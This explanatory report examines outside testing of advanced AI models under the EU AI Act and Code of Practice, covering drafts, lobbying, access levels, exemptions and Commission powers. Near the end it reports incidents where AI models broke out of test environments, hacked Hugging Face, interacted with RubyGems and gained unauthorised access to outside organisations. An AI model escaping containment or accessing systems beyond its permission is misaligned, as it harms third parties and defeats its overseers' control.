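# Independent evaluation of general-purpose AI models under the EU Code of Practice and the AI Act

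## How outside testing entered the EU's rules for advanced AI

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. Independent evaluation of such a model means testing by people who do not depend on the company that built it. Two texts govern this testing in the European Union. The AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, sets binding duties for companies that bring AI to the EU market. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which independent experts completed in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties on general-purpose models. Only the Code contains a commitment to outside testing before release, and its drafters rewrote that commitment in every version.

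A developer's duties grow with the amount of computation used to train its model. According to CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. Above 10^25, it counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, meaning that its misuse or failure could do harm across the Union. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all passed the higher threshold by mid-2025. The developer is the company that places such a model on the market, which the Act calls the "provider", and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises it. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August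 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance.

### A duty to test, with no named tester

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. Their evaluations must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and they must conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The article does not specify who should do any of this, so a company can meet its literal requirements even if its own staff run every test.

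The AI Act mentions independent outside testing in recital 114. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, and they guide how its articles are read but create no duties by themselves. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes the recital as saying that developers should carry out adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Much of the later dispute was about the words "as appropriate", which can mean that the developer may choose whichever kind it prefers. The drafters of the Code instead took them to mean that outside testing is the appropriate kind in some cases, and that somebody should work out which cases those are.

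### What a signature is worth

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, the body of member-state representatives, have confirmed as adequate for showing compliance with the Act. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright concern every developer of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter, which covers outside testing, concerns only the few whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than they would have if they proved compliance another way.

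How much certainty the Code gives signatories is open to argument. CSET describes a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company keeping to the Code also keeps to the Act. But the drafters wrote in the preamble to their March 2025 version that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", and the final Code includes the same reservation. A signatory that follows every measure is therefore in a good position, but regulators could still find that it has breached the Act.

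A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by the Act and has to demonstrate compliance by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means". It can propose its own methods, but CSET points out that the Code indicates how much depth and rigour the regulator may expect from non-signatories. A non-signatory that used no outside evaluators would presumably have to persuade the AI Office that its in-house testing was just as good.

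Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the Commission's list was shorter, with 21 signatories of the whole Code. They include four technology giants (Microsoft, Google, Amazon and IBM) and five companies known chiefly for their language models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Cohere and Aleph Alpha). The other twelve are ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, LINAGORA, Pleias, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it takes on the testing commitments but must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is still missing from the list, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Most of the signatories are small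 and probably far below the systemic-risk threshold, so perhaps half a dozen matter for outside testing.

### Four versions of one clause

Thirteen experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The AI Office had appointed them to chair or vice-chair four working groups. The group on governance covered outside testing. Its chair was Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, and its vice-chairs were Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

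The first draft of the Code appeared on 14 November 2024. It would have required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by evaluators such as the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators". It included no exemption and did not define an appropriate evaluator. In a list of open questions under the clause, the drafters asked when outside assessment might be counterproductive, what makes an evaluator suitable, and how the Code could allow for the immaturity of the industry. The Decoder questioned whether the AI Office had the expertise for the job and noted that the Act itself did not provide for such external audits.

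In the 354 responses to this draft, some respondents wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers worried about the shortage of evaluators. They also worried that a model would come to need an outside evaluator's approval before it could be sold, a "de facto pre-approval regime" that the Act had never set up.

In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published on 19 December 2024, the drafters tried to meet both camps by saying when outsiders were needed. They worked risk by risk. For a given systemic risk a signatory would bring in qualified external assessors before release if either of two things held:

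- it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market;
- it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the assessment needed material sensitive to national security.

A signatory that searched in good faith and found no suitable assessor could rely on its own assessment and explain why in its Model Report, where it describes to the AI Office how it assessed and reduced a model's systemic risks. To ease fears of pre-approval, the drafters made the report due only at release and let signatories reject an assessor's conclusions if they recorded the disagreement.

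The clause changed again after another 336 responses. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) required outside assessment of all the systemic risks a signatory had identified, but exempted two kinds of model entirely. The first was a model "safely derived" from another model. The second was a model "similarly safe as or safer than" a reference model. The reference model had to be on the market, free of known material flaws and transparent enough for the comparison. Unless it had reached the market before 2 May 2025, it also had to have gone through the Code's own risk process. To qualify as similar, the new model could not score higher than the reference model on tests of dangerous capability or introduce new modalities or risk scenarios.

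The March version was stricter than the December version in some cases and looser in others, because it dropped the test of whether a developer lacked expertise and made the requirement depend on whether the model added risk. Suppose a developer has experts in both hacking and biology, and its model is better than its rivals at hacking but no better at biology. The December version required outside testers only for the hacking risk, while the March version required them for every systemic risk the developer had identified. Now suppose a developer has no biologists, and its model is no more dangerous than one already on sale. That developer needed outside help under the December version but could claim an exemption under the March one.

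The drafters also made practical concessions. They postponed the duty to 2 November 2025 to give signatories time to find evaluators. They let signatories reject any evaluator who would not agree to protect trade secrets. After complaints, they removed the AI Office's leading role, explaining that they had never meant the Office to have a necessary role before release and that signatories could choose their own qualified assessors. For testing after release, they dropped the phrase "non-restrictive access" and settled for access through an API, which lets researchers query a model without holding a copy of it. In exchange, they extended that access to versions without the usual safeguards, such as helpful-only versions, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing.

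The final text of 10 July 2025 keeps outside evaluation before release as the default. It exempts a developer whose model counts as "similarly safe or safer", or who searches for a qualified evaluator but cannot find one.

### The case against a mandate

The fullest statement of the industry's objections comes from two unsigned papers in the German parliament's lobby register. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) shows that Microsoft Deutschland GmbH filed them and sent them to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025. The second date was after the 30 March deadline for comments to the drafters, but writing to a national ministry still made sense because member states sit on the AI Board, which had to judge whether the Code was adequate.

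In the February paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, Microsoft objected mainly to the depth of access. The December draft would have had companies give evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. Microsoft said this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies admit selected assessors on strict terms, with security and confidentiality restrictions. For testing after release, it preferred looser arrangements, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws).

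In its April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft objected in principle to requiring external tests. It argued that the science of evaluation was at an early stage, that few experts could assess systemic risk at the model level, and that nobody yet had well-founded criteria for judging whether an external test was valid. Microsoft said that requiring such tests would use up scarce risk-management resources "without clear value towards regulatory outcomes". It also argued that the requirement would exceed the Act, because it read recital 114 as letting developers choose between internal and external testing.

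Microsoft therefore asked for outside assessment to be optional, and for the Code to encourage it before release only if the model posed additional risk, the developer lacked the expertise to assess it, and qualified assessors were available. Microsoft took the first two conditions from the December draft but changed the "or" between them to "and". Under that wording, a developer with a strong in-house safety team would never meet the second condition, so the Code would not even encourage it to seek outside testing, however dangerous its new model was.

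The legal argument is weaker than the practical one. Recital 114 mentions both internal and external testing but leaves open who decides which is appropriate, and a voluntary code can go beyond what the law requires. The practical argument concerns the shortage of evaluators, a real problem that the drafters took into account.

### The case for a mandate

The strongest published reply was *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), written for the think tank Interface. It appeared on 20 March, between the two Microsoft papers and nine days after the third draft. Lisa Soder worked at Interface and Amin Oueslati at The Future Society, another policy organisation. Their first argument is about incentives. They argue that testing a general-purpose model leaves the tester much discretion over method, so a company that does all its own testing both chooses the tests and judges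 the results. They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where profit overrode internal safeguards.

Two of those examples, Enron and Wirecard, do not fit their argument well. Both companies had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, who kept approving the accounts. The scandals support the need for evaluators who are really independent of the company, which is harder to write into a code than a requirement that an outsider be present.

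Their second argument is consistency with other EU law, which already requires third-party assessment of high-risk medical devices and machinery. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also requires external scrutiny of the largest platforms every year, and the EU imposed that duty while the field of assessors was still young. The argument is a good answer to the claim that the market must mature first. It is a weaker answer to Microsoft's point about validity, because evaluators of AI models mostly lack the settled standards that boiler inspectors use.

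The third argument is that a mandate would help innovation rather than hinder it. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but small European firms that build products on another company's model get it on a "take it or leave it" basis. With independent results, these firms would know what they are buying, at a cost that Soder and Oueslati consider minimal compared with that of training. A mandate would also create steady demand for evaluators, which would ease the shortage that developers complained about.

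Microsoft wanted qualified evaluators to exist before developers had to use them, but Soder and Oueslati expected few to appear until that requirement was in place. They therefore asked for outside assessment by default, exempting only developers that found no qualified assessor in a four-week search. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and public money to help build the market, but the Code could not have provided either.

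The July text is a compromise between these demands, but it is closer to mandatory outside testing. As Soder and Oueslati wanted, outside testing is the default, and developers are exempt if they search for an evaluator and fail to find one. Microsoft had also asked for testing to depend on whether assessors were available. In-house expertise does not exempt a developer, though such an exemption would have let the largest companies avoid outside testing. Developers kept the exemption for models that add no material risk, which Soder and Oueslati would not have allowed, and the right to choose their evaluators. Microsoft signed the code even though it had asked for outside testing to be optional.

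## What developers must let outside evaluators do

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model before its release, "in addition to internal model evaluations" (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3.5; Samwald, Bengio et al.). A company therefore cannot leave all the testing to a contractor.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must assess four risks: that the model helps someone cause a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear disaster, that humans lose control of it, that it enables large-scale cyberattacks, and that people use it to manipulate the public or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks, such as threats to privacy or critical infrastructure. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for, so a developer may well need several of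 them.

Outside testing is part of the full risk assessment a signatory completes before it puts a model on the market. The signatory must redo that assessment if something, such as giving the model new tools, undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must normally do so every six months, though it can reuse earlier tests that are still valid. The lighter checks during training do not require outside evaluators, and the Code sets no deadline for outside testing of models used only in-house. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting consultations, warned in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that such models can still do harm through leaks, misuse by insiders or careless testing.

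### What evaluators get to work with

Outside evaluators should get the same kinds of resources as in-house teams. Appendix 3.4 lists these resources, which include adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this access covers the model's activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs), gradients (which show how small changes inside the network would alter the output), logits (the raw scores for each possible next word) and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). It also covers the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. An evaluator who has only the commercial version cannot easily tell whether the model is unable to explain how to culture a virus or its safeguards are preventing it from doing so.

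The developer must also supply information, including the standing instructions it gives the model, relevant training data and past test results. It must provide enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and enough engineering help to find bugs that make the model look weaker than it is. Without the evaluators' permission, it may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers, because it could use them to train the model to pass the tests.

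Evaluators need time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer can therefore allow less but should have a reason, such as that the evaluators are reusing a test they have already run on an earlier model.

How deep the access must go is less clear. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three levels:

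- Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought or from a helpful-only version. It might be enough for a minor update.
- Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as logits, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on their own data. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
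- White-box access opens up all the activations and gradients. It might suit a step change in capability.

Charnock and colleagues matched these levels to the Code's definition of "appropriate", which covers best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods. Under their scheme, a developer could often argue that black-box access is enough. But the Code also requires every evaluation to use state-of-the-art techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as fine-tuning. Evaluators cannot fine-tune a model they can only send prompts to, so grey-box access looks like the better default for a model with new capabilities.

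Deeper access also creates security risks. An evaluator with logits can work out details of a model's design that the developer wants to keep secret, and a leaked method for bypassing safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting evaluators' accounts and logging what evaluators do. The Code lets a developer weigh these risks when deciding how much access is adequate.

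### What the AI Office gets to read

The developer describes the testing in its Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires it to include all the relevant results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It must also describe the access and other resources it gave the outside evaluators, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. Measure 7.2 requires it to explain whether and how their input affected its decision to release the model. Under Measure 7.4, it must attach any reports the evaluators wrote, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must show that an exemption applied.

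The Model Report is due by the day of release. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain the decision to release the model, including any influence the evaluators had on it. It does not have to include the evaluators' own reports or describe the access they were given. The AI Office may therefore not see the outside findings until three weeks after the model's release.

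### The exemption for similarly safe models

A developer does not need outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Appendix 2 sets conditions for both models. The reference model must either have reached the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison, and must have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

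The new model then has to pass three tests:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- Its scores on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks are all equal to or below those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in tools or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

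The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a developer may need outside testers for hacking risks but not for biological ones. This was also true under the December 2024 draft.

For the same risk, the exemption covers both testing before release and the duty to give outside evaluators access after release. If the model is similarly safe for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report.

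ALLAI welcomed the duty to use outside evaluators but objected that this exemption lets signatories bypass it. It argued that even models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them, where and how. The exemption's conditions partly address this objection, because the developer has to compare scenarios, tools and safeguards as well as benchmark scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the exemption as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". That overstates what the exemption requires, because the developer makes the comparison itself and has to justify its conclusion to the AI Office, but nobody has to confirm that conclusion before release.

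There is good reason for some such exemption. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the rules for only about 5 to 15 developers. They cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Most of those would be well behind the best models, and testing them all would take up the time of evaluators who could be studying something new. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos called the clause "pretty broad ranging" but presented it as one of the provisions that keep the Code focused on the most advanced models.

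OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were all on the market before the Code, so they can serve as references without having gone through its risk assessment. This loophole is smaller than it looks, because a clearly more capable model should score higher than they do, and one materially higher score is enough to rule out the exemption for that risk. The comparison works only if the benchmarks are hard enough, since equal scores show very little when both models get nearly every question right.

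Small increases are a greater worry because they can add up. Suppose outside evaluators test a model that scores 60 on a biology benchmark. Its successor scores 62, and the developer skips outside testing because it considers the difference minor. If each new model can serve as the reference for the next, five such steps lead to a model that scores 70 and has never had an outside test, even though a 10-point increase would not be minor.

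The Code is ambiguous about whether it allows this. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the "full" risk assessment. A developer could argue that an exempted model has done so, because the exemption is part of the procedure. But Appendix 2 describes exempted models as having skipped parts of the full assessment, which suggests that they have not completed it and cannot serve as references. This stricter reading better fits the Code's instruction to interpret its terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The AI Office could settle this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

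A reference model can also lose its status, for instance when new evidence shows that its risks were unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model or carry out the testing it skipped. The Code does not automatically require the developer to withdraw the newer model from the market during that time.

### The exemption for a failed search

A developer is also exempt if it looks for qualified evaluators early enough and cannot appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days, the four weeks that Soder and Oueslati had wanted. A developer that finds nobody must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

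In principle that could change the decision, because Signatories have to leave a safety margin between the risk they estimate and the most they would accept, and a model that only its own developer has tested should need a wider one. But the Code does not specify how much wider, and the developer sets the margin. The Code also does not specify what terms a developer must offer evaluators, so a company could open a call with low pay, little access and strict secrecy, and then report that no qualified evaluator had accepted. The AI Office would see the company's justification in the Model Report and could reject it, but probably only after release.

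The timetable adds to the temptation. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Monday 1 March 2027 and has no evaluators under contract. With a 20-day call followed by 20 days of testing, and ignoring public holidays, it would have to start by 4 January:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The public call opens |
| 29 January | The call closes |
| 1 February | Testing starts |
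| 26 February | Testing and analysis end |
| 1 March | Release, with a full or interim Model Report |
| 22 March | Last day for a delayed full report |

This schedule leaves no time to choose among applicants, negotiate a contract or check an evaluator's security. It also leaves the developer only a weekend to act on the findings. Allowing ten working days for repairs would move the start to before Christmas. The model also has to be nearly finished by 1 February because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model can change so much in its last weeks of development that the evaluators' results no longer describe the version customers get.

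If the public call for evaluators fails, the developer skips the four weeks of outside testing and finishes sooner than if the call had succeeded. A company that intends to comply can avoid most of the delay by keeping evaluators under contract between releases, because it then needs no public call.

### Testing after release

Measure 3.5 requires developers to let outsiders keep testing a model after its release. Developers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the model for download. They must also publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants.

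Evaluators get more legal protection after release than before it. The developer may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and needs their permission to train on their prompts or the model's answers. It may not sue them or cut off their access for testing the model or publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws, which can delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

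Appendix 3.5 contains no such limit for testing before release. Measure 7.4 is written on the assumption that evaluators control the publication of their own findings, but it also makes allowance for confidentiality agreements, and a developer can write a strict one. An evaluator who finds something alarming before release may therefore be less free to publish it than one who finds the same thing after release.

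Measure 3.5 sets no date by which access must begin, and a company could argue that two or three evaluators are an adequate number. On the wider subject of evaluation, the AI Office met signatories on 17 July 2026 to discuss how information on models' real-world use could complement the tests done before release, as CADE reported in *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

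### How much the developer still decides

The developer chooses its evaluators, judges what access is adequate, and decides whether to release the model. ALLAI objects most strongly to the developer making the release decision, arguing that commercial companies should not determine which risks to society are acceptable. It also argues that the Code largely formalises what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing.

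Evaluators cannot veto a model's release. If they conclude that a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can still release it and explain in the Model Report how, if at all, their input affected the decision. This limits evaluators' influence, but a veto would have given private contractors a power that the Act reserves for the Commission and created the pre-approval regime that companies feared. Through the Model Report, a regulator at least learns of the disagreement and can act on it.

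The vague wording is a more serious weakness. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" in their glossary but not "adequate", the word that governs access, computing budgets, staffing and the number of evaluators after release. Flexible wording is useful because methods in this field change every few months, and a fixed list of tools from 2025 would already be out of date. But it also lets a developer give very little and still claim to comply, and the AI Office will have trouble proving otherwise until it says what it expects.

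*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that a more basic problem than access is that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The criticism is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must justify their criteria for acceptable risk and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. But those records are mostly confidential, so outsiders still cannot compare companies' choices.

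Other groups have been less critical of the duty itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the March 2025 draft made it harder for developers to opt out of outside assessment. WITNESS, a human rights group, recalls in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that it objected to the same draft for moving away from outside evaluation as the default. They could reach opposite conclusions because the draft had widened both the duty and the exemptions. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the final requirement for "some" models, arguing that outsiders add expertise and make the results easier to trust.

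### What signatories have done

In 2025, testing arrangements at two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell short of the Code's examples. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 included Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually cannot build new tests or repeat those that fail. When METR, another evaluation organisation, examined an OpenAI model, OpenAI assured it that the findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is useful, but it gives evaluators much less to check than the past results listed in Appendix 3.4.

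Neither case proves a breach. Sonnet 4 came out before the Code, and 20 days is an example rather than a fixed minimum. Sonnet 4.5 came out after the duties had started to apply, but the Commission had allowed signatories a year to adjust. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) reports that the Commission had said informally that during that year it would treat signatories who fell short as acting in good faith.

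That year is now over. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code. The AI Office is still developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

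The Commission is also considering much deeper access. In a *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The workshop questions include how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and models that the company uses only internally, and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay their findings.

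## The Commission's power to open up a model

Under the Code, developers choose their own evaluators and judge how much access is adequate. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the European Commission make those choices itself. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to change the model or take it off the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. By early December it had sent many demands for information but had apparently not yet tested a model.

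### When the AI Office may test a model

The Commission normally starts with a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers under Article 91. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists technical documentation, summaries of training data and Model Reports among the things the Commission can ask for. The request must give its purpose, its legal basis and a deadline, and the AI Office may talk to the developer before sending it.

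Testing falls under Article 92. The European Commission's *Article 92* reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus had amended other parts of the Act. It shows no changes to this article. The AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- It wants to check whether a developer is meeting its obligations, and the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground applies to any general-purpose model.
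- It wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. This ground applies only to models with systemic risk.

The AI Office has to ask for information before it can test a model to check compliance, but it can skip that step to investigate a systemic risk, which matters if the risk is urgent. The article suggests that such an investigation would follow "in particular" an alert from the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who have advised the AI Office since June 2026. That wording implies that the AI Office can also act without an alert, although Christoph describes the alert as if it were a precondition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel must approve an alert. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to send a developer a request for information, though the AI Office can refuse.

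On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented, but does not need its consent. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards, but the developer cannot delay an evaluation by insisting on one. Finally, the Commission sends a request for access that states its reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing. The AI Office can run the tests itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to run them.

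### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after enforcement began.

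Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. Access may include, but is not limited to, every level that the developer gives its own employees.

The Commission's decision must specify the means of access, the components it covers and the deadline. It may also set minimum speeds for the connection. A test might involve thousands of long tasks, so a developer could make it impractical by slowing the model's responses. The regulation forbids technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation.

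The main limit is that access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. To find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the AI Office would have good reason to ask for a helpful-only version, but probably not for access to the servers. Server access would be much more relevant to finding out whether a model could copy its own weights to another computer.

The Commission can also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests. A developer that could read the AI Office's prompts might train on them or work out what the investigators suspect. But logs also help a company notice when somebody has stolen weights or misused an account. The regulation therefore allows the Commission to require this only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. It does not specify how the two sides should protect the weights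 while logging is off.

Under the regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination.

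A developer might challenge this power in court. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. The developer could argue that blocking a model before proceedings begin is more than a detailed arrangement. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only lets it act sooner.

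### Orders and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. An evaluation can therefore lead to changes in a model without a fine.

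If a developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation. If the developer later breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin considers restricting a model one of the strongest tools in the Act, but he told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers can reply that they have shut the model down and moved on to another. This is a serious problem when companies replace their best models every few months. Binding commitments about how a company tests and contains its models could outlast an order about a single model.

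The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The same maximum applies to refusing to let the Commission test a model and to breaking the rules the test was meant to check. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but that figure seems to come from Article 99, which concerns other offences.

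The Commission will not impose fines quickly. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for access to a model, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings can extend it further.

### The first requests

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Other accounts are consistent with that date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission confirmed that number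 on 1 September, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026). A Reuters interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, dates the requests only to "late August" (*EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*, Dunya News, 2026).

Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests went to developers of the most advanced models around the world. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked about copyright and transparency, apparently in a later round.

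The questions about external evaluation are the first known use of the Commission's powers to check on outside testing. The answers could show, for example, whether signatories still give evaluators only a week with a model. But the Commission can use them only to check a developer's account of its practices, not to test the model itself. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Soares quotes, called the requests a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act".

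The AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies disclosed two incidents in July. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and made formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

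The Scientific Panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the two companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment. They also had to state whether any case had affected the EU and what they had since changed in their risk assessment, safety and security. The AI Office had reason to ask about every case, because OpenAI had not filed a required report on an incident in May. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report the incident, in which models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing code.

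On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Its sources, people familiar with the matter, expected proceedings to open in December or possibly January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

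That statement is the best evidence on whether the Commission has used Article 92. It means that the Commission had not demanded access to either company's models by early December, and there is no sign that it has evaluated anyone else's. This is not surprising, because the powers had been in force for only four months. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act within months of the Act applying to the largest platforms in August 2023, but imposed no fines in those early cases during the first year.

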